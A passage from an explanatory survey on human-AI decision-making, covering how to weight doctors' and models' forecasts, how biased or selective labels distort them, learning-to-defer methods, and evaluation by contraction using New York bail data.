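apart from a small allowance for whatever the models can still predict. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor identifies 70% of the ill but also suspects illness in 30% of the healthy. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, so using the doctor's opinion cuts the squared error from 0.25 to 0.21. If the covariance is zero, the formula ignores the doctor.

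In a test on chest X-rays, people were less accurate than the models on average, but their judgment improved predictions for a group that made up nearly 30% of patients. The researchers exclude tasks with selective labels and tasks in which a prediction changes the outcome.

A person's opinion can also add real information without changing the decision. If a hospital treats everyone with a risk above 20% and the model estimates a patient's risk at 60%, the hospital will treat the patient whether a doctor's opinion moves the estimate to 45% or 75%. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from keeping the model's choice after hearing the person's opinion. This value is zero unless some possible opinion would change the action.

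They tested the distinction with five radiologists, five conditions and 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists' opinions substantially improved the predictions. When the two kinds of error were treated as equally bad, larger improvements in prediction tended to come with larger improvements in the decision, in all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. The researchers then treated a false alarm as five times as bad as a missed case, so that treatment made sense only if the probability of the condition was above 83%. Consulting the radiologist then had no estimated value in 18 of the 25 combinations. On average, it had none in 97% of the cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most. The study took the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth, so it would have counted an error that most radiologists made as correct.

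### Why calibrated forecasts are not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that an organisation cannot safely replace these calculations with a simple rule, such as following the more confident forecaster, even if both forecasters are calibrated. The table gives an invented example in which a doctor and a model each estimate the risk of illness for 150 patients.

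| Doctor's estimate | Model's estimate | Patients | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 80% | 40% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 30 | 20 |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. The doctor gives 100 patients an 80% risk of illness, and 80 of them are ill. The doctor gives another 50 patients a 40% risk, and 20 of them are ill. The same is true of the model. If each diagnoses illness whenever the risk is above 50%, each makes 40 mistakes. Averaging the two estimates, or following whichever is further from 50%, produces 60 mistakes, because both rules diagnose illness in all 40 patients about whom the two disagree, and none of those patients is ill. A hospital that knew how many patients were ill for each pair of estimates could make just 10 mistakes by diagnosing illness whenever the two estimates match, even at 40%, and not when they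 differ.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the forecasters' probabilities into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate forecaster. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same forecaster. The only important exception is when another forecaster gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Following that forecaster is safe because calibrated forecasters are always right when they are certain. The exception doesn't extend to a forecast of 95%, which may be much less accurate in the cases where the other forecaster disagrees. The exception suggests letting one party decide and the other overrule only obvious mistakes.

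Combining a person's forecast with a model's can work given extra knowledge, such as that their errors are independent, or data on how the two forecasts together relate to outcomes. Nobody can guarantee that the errors are independent, so Peng and colleagues favour the data. But if the outcomes in those data are biased, an organisation that uses them to decide whom to trust will learn a biased answer. Even the exception for certainty fails, because a model can predict with certainty, and correctly, that a child will stay at home even though the child is in danger.

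### How a biased label distorts the weights

Suppose the hospital from the first example trains its model on a label that contains an error, Y = Y* + e. The error varies between patients with a variance of 3, perhaps because the label is the cost of care and some patients have better access to care than others. The model reproduces this error but the doctor does not, and all the errors are independent. Measured against patients' actual needs, the model's error rises from 1 to 1 + 3 = 4, while the doctor's stays at 2. The model's best weight therefore falls from 0.67 to 2/(4 + 2) = 0.33, and the joint estimate has an error of 1.33.

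A hospital that has only the labels will reach the opposite conclusion. The model's error against the label is still 1, because both contain the same bias. The doctor's error appears to be 2 + 3 = 5, because the doctor's estimates don't contain that bias. The weights that best predict the label therefore give the model 5/6. The hospital would measure an error of 0.83 for the joint estimate, but the actual error is (5/6)² × 4 + (1/6)² × 2 = 2.83. Patients would be better off if the hospital used only the doctor's estimates, which have an error of 2.

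Now suppose the doctor has the same bias, perhaps because the labels are doctors' past judgments. Averaging cannot reduce an error that both estimates contain in full:

m × e + (1 − m) × e = e

The weights affect only the independent errors, so the model's best weight returns to 0.67. The joint estimate has an error of 3 + 0.67 = 3.67, and no choice of weights could bring it below 3. The hospital would measure an error of 0.67 against the label, the same as it would with accurate labels.

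The table compares these cases and adds one in which the doctor has half the bias, so a 2-point error in the label shifts the doctor's estimate by 1 point. The table measures errors against patients' actual needs.

| Who has the bias | Doctor's error | Model's error | Best model weight | Joint error | Model weight tuned on the label | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
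| Model only | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| Model, and half of it in the doctor | 2.75 | 4 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.73 | 2.93 |
| Model and doctor | 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 3.67 |

Tuning on the label distorts the weights most when the doctor doesn't share the label's bias, because the doctor's unbiased judgments then count as errors when they differ from the label. When the doctor fully shares the bias, tuning finds the right weights, but the joint estimate is at its least accurate.

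To set the best weights, the hospital needs to estimate the variance of the bias, B. If the doctor doesn't share the bias, the model's best weight is 2 / (3 + B). A hospital that believes B is between 1 and 3 should therefore give the model a weight between 0.33 and 0.5. The hospital can replace this guess by auditing a sample of cases to measure the actual errors of the model and the doctor. In this example, tuning the weights to predict the biased label is worse than relying on the doctor alone if B is greater than 2.

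A bias that is the same for every patient is much easier to handle. If the hospital knows that the label overstates everyone's need by 2 points, it can subtract 2 from the model's estimates and go back to a weight of 0.67.

### Overlapping evidence

A person and a model can make related errors even when the labels are sound, because they use some of the same evidence. Amin and colleagues represent the evidence as many small clues, some of which the person sees and some of which the model uses. Their overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. Someone who knew λ could discount the repeated evidence, and the model's advice would then never make their decisions worse.

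The researchers instead study a person who treats the advice as independent. A doctor who sees a shadow on an X-ray might take the model's agreement as confirmation, although the model is responding to the same shadow. If precision, τ, is the inverse of the error variance and T is the sum of the precisions of the base rate, the person and the model, the assisted person's expected squared error is

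1/T + 2λ × τ(model) / T²

The first term would be the error if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the cost of the overlap. When λ is below one half, advice helps even if the model is weak. When λ is above one half, advice from a weak model makes the person worse, and it helps only if

τ(model) > (2λ − 1) × (τ(base rate) + τ(person))

For example, suppose the person already has two-thirds of the model's clues, and the base rate and the person each have a precision of 1. The model's advice then makes the person's judgment worse if the model's precision is below 0.67. Between 0.67 and about 1.11, the assisted person does better than either alone, and above 1.11 the model does better by itself. If the person already had more than three-quarters of the model's clues, the assisted person would never be the best option.

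Amin and colleagues conclude that as models improve, a model alone will eventually be more accurate than a person using its advice, unless people learn to use advice better. They assume that the model's prediction and the person's judgment are both right on average about the construct, so their conclusion does not apply to biased labels. In the hospital example, a model that predicted the label perfectly would still have an error of 3, compared with the doctor's 2.

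### When the person has different aims

So far, we have assumed that the person and the organisation want the same thing. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, asks when an organisation should leave a decision to someone who has private information but different aims, and uses the Allegheny hotline as an example. Suppose the county wants to investigate any report with a risk above 20%, but the worker finds investigations burdensome and would start one only above 40%. They would then disagree about reports with a risk between 20% and 40%.

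Suppose the county would investigate a report that the score puts at 30%. If the worker will learn from the call whether the risk is 10% or 60%, the county should delegate, because the worker will drop the report at 10% and investigate it at 60%, just as the county would if it had heard the call. If the call can only move the estimate to 25% or 35%, the worker will drop the report in both cases, even though the county would have investigated it. Xu proves that delegation is strictly better only if the private information can move the estimate below both cutoffs in some cases and above both in others.

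Better information can make such a worker less useful. Suppose the call moves the risk for reports with a score of 45% to either 42% or 48%. The worker investigates all of them, as the county wants. A more perceptive worker might learn that the risk is 30% for half of them and 60% for the other half. This worker drops the reports at 30%, which the county would have investigated. Keeping a human in the loop by default can therefore make some decisions worse.

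Xu's rule requires knowing the worker's aims, and biased labels make those hard to work out. If a worker investigates families whose children are in danger but unlikely to be removed, data on removals will make the worker's cutoff look too low. Yet the worker's decisions may fit the county's real aim better than the model's predictions do.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, also allow for a person with private information and different aims. They argue that a developer should design recommendations for their effect on the person's decision. In an online experiment, each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when unsure. They made better decisions than unassisted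 participants and than the best algorithm alone. If a developer has data only on unassisted decisions, McLaughlin and Spiess recommend learning from the mistakes in them. With a biased label, some of those apparent mistakes are correct decisions. In the hospital example, the label accounted for 3 of the doctor's apparent error of 5.

A model whose aims differ from a person's can sometimes help them more than one that shares their aims. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms that draw up a shortlist from which a person chooses. In its example, a driver has three possible routes and picks the best one 90% of the time, but mistakes the second-best for it the other 10%. An algorithm that wrongly ranks the worst route above the second-best will offer the best and the worst, and the driver will always choose correctly between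 them.

If only the best option has value to the person, the most helpful algorithm ranks that option first and all the others in reverse order. An algorithm that ranks the best option anywhere but first always does harm. So a hiring model trained on a biased label might be harmless if the bias only reorders weak candidates, but not if it moves the strongest candidate out of first place. This result applies when a person makes the final choice from a shortlist, and it doesn't justify averaging a biased estimate with a sound one.

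### Should the court overrule the judge?

With selective labels, past data may not even show whether the person or the model is right. In the bail example, the model's score of 10% is accurate for the 600 calm defendants whom the judge would release. Suppose the court trusts the score and also releases the 400 agitated ones. The model predicts that 40 of them will reoffend. The actual number will be 200 if agitation is a sign of danger, as in the original example, or 40 if it has nothing to do with reoffending.

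Both possibilities would have produced the same records of 600 releases, 60 reoffenders and 400 people without an outcome. The judge may be preventing 200 offences, or may be detaining 400 people who are no more dangerous than those released. The test for added information cannot tell the two apart, because it compares outcomes after different decisions, and the detained defendants have no outcomes.

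The court can still work out what it would have to believe to overrule the judge. If its policy is to release people whose risk is below 20%, it should release the 400 only if they would reoffend less than twice as often as the people the judge releases. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) develops a Bayesian method for this kind of sensitivity analysis. The method shows how the forecast effects of a decision algorithm change with the strength of the unrecorded information. In tests on synthetic data, it accurately recovered the true effects under a variety of conditions.

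Another approach is to choose a policy that works even if past decisions depended on a limited amount of private information. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) assumes a bound on how strongly such information influenced those decisions, and divides cases between people and an algorithm accordingly. In a simulation where the people had useful private information, a cautious algorithm alone almost never outperformed them. People and the algorithm together outperformed people alone when the assumed bound was close to the true one. A real court would have to choose the bound by judgment, because it can't be determined from the court's records.

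### How private information both helps and misleads

When a decision cannot affect the outcome, as in the jellybean task that Guerdan and colleagues discuss, private information can only help. A judge's private information, however, also determines which outcomes the model learns from. Agitated defendants reoffend 40 percentage points more often than calm ones, which is why the judge's opinion deserves weight, but the same difference causes the model's error in the selection formula. If the judge had decided by tossing a coin, the model's score would be correct and the judge's opinion would be worthless. When private information influences selection, a judge who has more of it gives better advice but produces worse training data. A model is therefore most likely to mislead an organisation in the cases where the person has the most to add.

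### Using the person's intended decision as an input

An experiment can separate these possibilities if it records what the person would have done. Suppose the court asks the judge for a recommendation on all 1,000 defendants, then releases a random tenth of them whatever the judge recommends. Among the 60 calm defendants released, about 6 reoffend, and among the 40 agitated ones, about 20 do. A model that uses only the defendants' records learns the correct average of 26%. If the court detains everyone whose estimated risk is above 20%, it would detain all the defendants, including the 600 calm ones whom the judge would have released. A model that also uses the judge's recommendation learns that the risk is 10% when the judge favours release and 50% when the judge favours detention. Because the first risk is below the cutoff and the second is above it, the court knows that it should not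 overrule this judge.

Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that a rule learned from a large and perfectly run experiment can do worse than experts who know more than the experiment recorded. A rule that also uses the expert's intended decision can do at least as well as both the expert and the ordinary rule, even if the expert is consistently wrong, because the best rule can then be to do the opposite of what the expert intends.

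Using a person's action as an input to a policy can bring a large gain. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) gives an example in which the reward from an action depends on one recorded trait and one hidden trait, each present in half of all cases. The best policy based only on the recorded trait earns an average of 0.4. If a person could see the hidden trait and their action fully revealed it, a policy that also used that action would earn an average of 1.0. The gain would be smaller if the action revealed less.

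It is hard to get people to report their intentions carefully. Laurendeau and colleagues point out that people have little reason to think hard about a choice that an algorithm will make for them, especially after it has repeatedly gone against their wishes. For treatments with several stages, they propose that doctors make the actual decisions until an algorithm would do better. The algorithm then takes over and uses the doctors' earlier decisions as inputs. Their example is a trial in which 630 patients with chronic back pain received randomly assigned treatments at two stages. The trial did not record what doctors would have recommended, so they consider combining it with hypothetical records on 1,000 patients whose doctors chose the treatment.

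## How should cases be divided between the model and the person?

Averaging the model's and the person's judgments, or using the person's intended decision as an input, requires the person to study every case. Deferral saves much of that work because the model passes only some cases to the person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of online platforms, where an algorithm filters out content that is easily recognised as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest.

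The oldest deferral rules use only the model's confidence. They give every passed-on case the same penalty, c, and let the model decide whenever it is at least 1 − c sure of its answer (80% sure if c is 0.2). This treats the person as equally reliable in every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, instead take account of the person's strengths and weaknesses. In their example, a model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

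### The standard rule

Let s be 1 if a case goes to the person and 0 if the model decides it. Madras and colleagues train the model and the deferral rule to minimise the sum, over all past cases, of

(1 − s) × loss(Y, model) + s × loss(Y, person)

The sum is smallest when each case goes to whoever has the lower expected loss. If all errors are equally bad, Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best rule is to pass a case on when

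P(person's answer = Y | X) ≥ max over y of P(Y = y | X)

The left side is how often the person's answer matches the label in cases with these features, and the right side is how often the model's best guess matches it. If the doctor matches the label for 80% of such patients and the model for 70%, the patient goes to the doctor. The private information, Z, does not appear in the formula, but it raises the left side. A developer can therefore learn when a person's extra knowledge helps without knowing what it is.

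Mozannar and Sontag turn the rule into a training method by treating "pass on" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct label and, whenever the person was right, to "pass on" as well. With enough data, the outputs become proportional to the quantities in the rule. In the example, these are 0.7 for "ill", 0.3 for "healthy" and 0.8 for "pass on", which become 39%, 17% and 44% when scaled to total 100%. The model chooses the answer with the largest output, which here is "pass on".

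Training the model and the rule together can also make better use of a simple model. Suppose a model can only separate cases with a straight line, and no single line works for everyone. Joint training can leave one group to the expert and fit the line well to the other group, whereas a model trained alone would fit a poor compromise between the two. This assumes that people judge the passed-on cases as well as they judged the same kinds of case before. However, *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that an unbalanced mix of passed-on cases can make people less accurate.

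### Misrouting under a proxy label

The standard rule scores both the person and the model against Y. Suppose a county investigates 100 hotline reports with identical records and learns every outcome. A worker has already heard each call and judged whether the child is at risk.

| Worker's judgment | Child at risk? | Child removed? | Reports | Worker scored against removal | Worker scored against risk |
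|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | Yes | Yes | 10 | Right | Right |
| At risk | Yes | No | 20 | Wrong | Right |
| At risk | No | No | 5 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Not at risk | Yes | No | 5 | Right | Wrong |
| Not at risk | No | No | 60 | Right | Right |

The records are identical, so the model answers "no" for all 100 reports. If accuracy is measured against removal, the model is right 90% of the time and the worker 75%, so the reports stay with the model. But the worker is right about risk 90% of the time, compared with 65% for the model, so every report should have gone to the worker. The model misses all 35 children at risk, and the worker would have missed five.

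For yes-or-no answers, the distortion follows a simple formula:

accuracy on the label = accuracy on the construct − P(right about the construct, Y ≠ Y*) + P(wrong about the construct, Y ≠ Y*)

The label and the construct differ for 25 children. The worker is right about 20 of them and wrong about five, so the worker's measured accuracy is 90% − 20% + 5% = 75%. The model is wrong about all 25, which raises its measured accuracy from 65% to 90%. The rule therefore passes fewer cases to a person who often recognises what the label misses than to one who shares the label's bias.

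Weighting the errors differently can hide the problem. If the county counts a missed removal as more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule does send these reports to the worker. But the worker's 20 correct warnings still count as false alarms, and a worker who noticed only the ten children who were later removed would score better.

Madras and colleagues call the label Y the "ground truth". De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that methods of this kind assume the label captures the task that the person and the model share. This assumption also affects the fairness penalty that Madras and colleagues add to guard against biased people, because the penalty compares false positive and false negative rates between groups, and both rates depend on Y. If Y understates one group's needs, a doctor who recognises those needs will seem to make too many false positives in that group.

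Later research has mostly kept the assumption. According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), theoretical work on deferral generally assumes that developers have the labels and costs they need or can obtain them with no limit on spending. The paper's own method reduces how often developers must consult experts during training. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes labelled examples with an observed answer from the experts, and lists missing annotations among the problems that would need a further model.

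### Learning from experts who agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues, who trained a model partly on call workers' decisions, avoid scoring people against the label. They first fit a model that predicts the worker's decision, D, from the recorded features. They then keep the cases where this model gives one decision a probability above 95% and the worker made that decision. If the model is calibrated, whatever kind of model it is, workers make the predicted decision in at least 95% of the cases where its probability is above 95%. A lower probability doesn't show that workers disagree, because the model may fail to predict decisions on which they agree.

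A confident prediction may still come from one person's habits. If a single worker takes most of the night calls and always investigates a certain kind, the model will predict that decision confidently. The next step is therefore to calculate how the prediction would change if one worker's past cases counted slightly more. For worker h, with n cases, the influence on the prediction f(x) is

influence(h, x) = (1/n) × df(x)/dε, at ε = 0

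where each of that worker's cases has a weight of 1 + ε. A technique from robust statistics, the influence function, estimates this without retraining the model for each worker. It requires a smooth loss function, which rules out decision trees for this step, though the final model can be of any type.

A case passes the check if the influence is spread over enough workers and mostly supports the predicted decision. To measure the spread, De-Arteaga and colleagues rank workers by influence and take the average rank, weighted by influence. The result is 1 if one worker has all the influence and 5.5 if ten workers share it equally. For the hotline, they required a value above 4, with more than 80% of the influence in the predicted direction. A case also passed if every worker's influence was negligible.

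They then build a new label, a step they call label amalgamation:

combined label = D where workers agree, Y everywhere else

A developer can also use workers' agreement in only one direction. If every removed child was at risk but many children at risk are not removed, it makes sense to replace the removal outcome with the workers' decision only in cases they consistently investigate.

They prove that the combined label is on average at least as close to the construct as Y is if, among the cases where workers agree, D matches the construct at least as often as Y does. The proof is short because the combined label is identical to Y in all other cases. Suppose workers agree on 40% of cases, and in those cases their decisions are right 90% of the time and the recorded outcomes 70%. The combined label's error rate across all cases is then eight percentage points lower than Y's. But the theorem's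 condition cannot be checked from the records, because it is about the construct.

Agreement among experts can also guide decisions directly. In the hybrid version, a model of the experts' decisions handles the cases on which they agree, and a model of the outcomes handles the rest. Smaller hospitals could use this version to draw on the expertise of a leading one. In the deferral version, the system gives no recommendation where experts agree and specialises in the other cases. One weakness of this version is that it leaves to experts the cases in which their private information mattered least. If the recorded features predict a decision almost perfectly, private information can have changed it only rarely.

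### Tests of label amalgamation

De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated 20 triage experts using emergency patients' real vital signs. The label was hospital admission. The construct, priority care, also covered patients who were over 65 or in severe pain. The table gives each method's AUC, measured against the construct.

| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Standard deferral | Combined labels | Hybrid |
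|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate on most patients, random on the rest | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.767 | 0.858 | 0.794 |
| Very accurate on most patients, usually wrong on the rest | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.769 | 0.860 | 0.798 |
| Half of the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.774 | 0.816 | 0.790 |
| All experts turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.776 | 0.807 | 0.790 |
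| All experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.774 | 0.602 | 0.539 |

Training on combined labels worked best in the first four settings, even where a model of the experts' decisions alone was worse than guessing. The hybrid did no better than a model trained on outcomes. Many biased decisions did little harm because they were too unpredictable to pass the 95% test, or because only some of the experts made them.

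In the last setting, all the experts had the same absolute bias, and the model learned it from the combined labels. Standard deferral was almost unaffected because it compares people's decisions with recorded admissions. Even a flawed label can therefore protect against shared bias, but label amalgamation removes that protection wherever experts agree.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating a large change in how often the model selects one group compared with another as a warning sign. In the last setting, switching to combined labels changed the gap between women and men by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other settings with biased experts. A change does not prove bias, because correcting a biased label also changes who is selected. For example, a health programme that stopped using cost as its label should select more Black patients.

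The researchers also tested the method on 46,544 hotline referrals from Allegheny County between 2010 and 2014, before the county used a screening model. They trained models on removal, on workers' decisions and on combined labels, then checked the highest-scoring quarter of investigated calls against two outcomes that weren't used to train any of the models. These were whether the investigator found the allegations substantiated and whether the family was offered services.

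The model trained on workers' decisions found many more substantiated cases and families offered services than the model trained on removal, but it was much worse at predicting removal. Combined labels did considerably better than the removal model on those two outcomes and predicted removal about as well. Standard deferral also predicted removal about as well, but was clearly worse on the other two outcomes, as the hotline example suggests.

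These results are good evidence that workers respond to dangers that removal does not capture, but weaker evidence that the workers are right. The outcomes exist only for calls that workers chose to investigate, and staff of the same agency decide whether allegations are substantiated. If call workers and investigators share a mistaken belief about some families, both the combined label and the test would reflect it. Combining the labels changed the racial mix of the highest-scoring quarter of calls only a little, with 50.0% involving a Black child, compared with 48.8% when removal was the label and 40.5% among all calls.

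### Learning from the outcomes of chosen actions

Standard deferral needs a correct answer for every past case. Many records instead show only what happened after the action that someone chose. A lender knows the profit at the interest rate it offered, not at the rates it might have offered. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, train a deferral rule on such data. They maximise the average, over past cases, of

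d × (r − C) + (1 − d) × (π/π₀) × r

Here d is the probability of passing the case to the person, r is the recorded reward, and C is the cost of the person's time. π is the probability that the model would choose the action that was taken, and π₀ is the probability that people chose it. Dividing by π₀ is the same reweighting that corrects for selective labels, so it also needs overlap.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Doctors gave drug A to 80, of whom 40 recovered, and drug B to 20, of whom 15 recovered, so the doctors' overall recovery rate is 55%. To estimate the recovery rate if the model gave everyone drug B, the formula counts each of the 15 recoveries five times, which gives 75%. Because this is higher than the doctors' rate, all the patients go to the model even if the doctors' time costs nothing.

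This is correct only if the doctors had no private information. Suppose they gave drug B to the 20 patients who looked mildly ill, and that it would cure only 30% of the others. If everyone received drug B, 15 + 24 = 39 patients would recover, 16 fewer than under the doctors. The error is entirely in the estimate for the model, because the 55% is a count of what happened under the doctors' decisions.

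Gao and colleagues assume that no such information exists. People still help in their experiments, because a simple model cannot learn everything in the data. On a set of images labelled by 18 people, deferral with joint training raised the total reward from 66.5 to 79.2 for a very small model, and from 77.7 to 86.4 for a larger one. On a text task where five people's accuracy ranged from 64% to 93%, the total reward was 250 for people alone and 231 for the model alone. A system that could choose which person to ask earned 270 and never chose the least accurate one. When 0.3 points were deducted for each human decision, the advantage disappeared and the system relied on the model.

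A longer version, *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023), adds two safeguards. Where people have always taken the same action, the method can treat their consistency as expertise, as De-Arteaga and colleagues do. It also sends people any cases that look unlike the training data.

### Allowing for private information

The assumed bound on how strongly private information influenced past decisions is usually a number, Λ, of at least 1. Among people with the same record, private information can multiply or divide the odds of an action by at most Λ. In the drug example, the chance of receiving drug B was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If Λ is 2, a particular patient's chance was between 11% and 33%, so the correct weight was between 3 and 9 instead of exactly 5. All combinations of weights within these limits form an uncertainty set.

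Gao and Yin judge each way of dividing the cases by its worst result over this set and choose the one whose worst result is best, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*. This approach is appealing because passing every case to the doctors is always an option, and it gives exactly the doctors' results whatever they knew. If the method measures each option by its gain over the doctors, its choice should not do worse than they do. This guarantee holds only if Λ is large enough, there is plenty of data and the doctors keep deciding as before.

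The weights must average 5 over the 20 patients, so if Λ is 2, the recovery rate if everyone got drug B could be anywhere from 55%, which is the doctors' own rate, to 85%. If Λ is 3, the range is 35% to 88%, and a cautious system passes the patients on to the doctors, which is the right choice here. The doctors in this example always followed what they saw, so no finite Λ describes them exactly, but 3 is large enough for the system to make that choice. A developer who assumed 1.5 would let the model treat everyone.

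Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, extend Mozannar and Sontag's method to data with private information. They calculate the cost of deferral partly from each past case's outcome, which makes training unstable, according to Li and colleagues. For example, suppose a patient's expected result is between 5 and 15 without treatment and between 8 and 18 with it. If the doctor treated the patient and the recorded result was 17, the cost of deferral is 5 − 17 = −12. If the result was 9, perhaps by chance, the cost is 5 − 9 = −4.

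Li and colleagues use only the ranges. Their target for the probability of deferral is the length of the overlap divided by the total length covered, here 7/13, or 54%. The midpoints differ by 3 in favour of treatment. The method scales this difference by the total length and gives treatment a probability of 61% and no treatment 39%. The system chooses the largest of the three numbers, so a model that matched these targets would choose treatment for this patient instead of deferring, even though the ranges overlap heavily.

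In a simulation where the true Λ was about 12, Li and colleagues' method did better than nearly all the other learned policies at almost every assumed value of Λ. The methods of Gao and Yin and of Ghoummaid and Shalit did much worse when the assumed value was far from the true one. In 200 partly simulated datasets based on an infant health programme, Li and colleagues' method again did better than nearly all the alternatives, and it deferred less than a third as often as Ghoummaid and Shalit's.

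However, the overlap measures doubt about which action is better on average for people with a given record, not whether the person deciding knows which action is better in a particular case. Two hospitals with the same ranges would get the same targets even if the doctors in one had much better results overall. Li and colleagues also prove that a model that comes close to its targets will do nearly as well as a policy that follows them exactly, but this does not show that the targets divide the cases in the best way.

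### What each method assumes about the experts

| Method | Assumption about the experts | Allows for private information? | Allows for a proxy label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deferral (Madras and colleagues; Mozannar and Sontag) | They will match the label as often as before in each kind of case | Yes, if every case has a label | No |
| Label amalgamation (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | Where they agree, they are right at least as often as the label | No | Yes, where experts agree |
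| Deferral from chosen actions (Gao and colleagues) | They knew nothing relevant beyond the record and will decide as before | No | No |
| Worst-case deferral (Gao and Yin) | Private information changed their choices by a limited amount, and they will decide as before | Yes, up to Λ | No |
| Deferral from overlapping ranges (Li and colleagues) | As for worst-case deferral, and they are worth consulting when the ranges overlap | Yes, up to Λ | No |

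A child-abuse hotline needs a method that accounts for both private information and a proxy label, and none of these methods fully does. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that developers can combine label amalgamation with reweighting for missing outcomes, but the combination still does not account for private information. The methods that do would treat removal from the home as the outcome that matters, so even with a better value for Λ, they could still leave the model to decide on reports about children who are in danger but likely to stay at home.

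## How can one tell whether the person or the model decides better?

Anyone who divides cases between a person and a model, or combines their judgments, needs to know which one decides better. Selective labels often rule out a direct comparison. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. The repayment records could show that loan officers had been too generous, but not that they had been too strict, because refused applicants had no repayment outcomes.

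A good score on the recorded cases does not show whether the model decides better than the person, because that also depends on how well the person already decides. The model in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) was trained on bail cases in New York City and had an AUC of 0.707 among released defendants. Even a model with a much higher AUC could not have improved on judges who already ranked defendants perfectly by risk, while one with a much lower AUC would have been useful if the judges had released people at random.

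The person may also have aims that the label omits. In the hospital example, the biased label made the model look better than the doctor when the doctor actually decided better. Researchers have found better ways to deal with missing outcomes than with omitted aims.

### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) proposed a method called contraction, which uses only the comparisons for which outcomes exist. It works only if the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random and the judges differ in how many people they release.

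Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear the cases of 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 later fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. A researcher ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by the model's predicted risk and hypothetically detains the ten riskiest. Their outcomes are on record, and six of the ten failed to appear. That leaves 80 people released and 12 failures to appear, compared with the strict judge's 14 at the same release rate.

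| Who chooses the ten extra people to detain | Released | Fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the lenient judge's own decisions) | 90 | 18 |
| Chance | 80 | 16 |
| The strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| The model | 80 | 12 |

The method allows for selection bias in the model. If bias in the training data had made the ranking less accurate, the model would have picked fewer of the people who failed to appear to detain, and its result would be worse. But the comparison is fair only if both judges see the same mix of people, and it covers only release rates up to that of the most lenient judge. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that contraction has no outcomes for the kinds of defendant whom every judge detains.

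The result of 12 failures also reflects both the lenient judge's decisions and the model's. If all ten people whom the lenient judge detained would have failed to appear, although their records looked ordinary, a model working alone might detain only two of them, along with the 18 riskiest of the other 90. If nine of those 18 would have failed to appear, the model would release 80 people with 17 failures, 9 among the remaining 72 and 8 among those the lenient judge had detained. That is worse than the strict judge's result. Contraction therefore favours the model if lenient judges are unusually good at using private information.

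Chen and colleagues use differences between judges to train a model, and they describe earlier methods based on several decision-makers as largely heuristic. Treating the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable makes it clearer which conclusions follow from random assignment and which need more assumptions.

### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues applied contraction to data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law requires judges there to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court, so the researchers used that as the label. Their model combined many small decision trees and used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

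Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, a group with an average predicted risk of 62.6%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear. This alone does not prove that the judges made a mistake, because they may have known the risk and thought detention too harsh. But even a judge who detains people only when the risk is high should detain the riskiest first. If judges did this, the additional people whom stricter judges detain would mostly be near the top of the model's risk ranking.

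The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The stricter group could have made all its additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from there. The rest were spread across defendants with lower predicted risk.

The table shows what these extra detentions achieved, and what they could have achieved if a model had chosen whom to detain. The figures for chance follow from the release rate of 82.9%.

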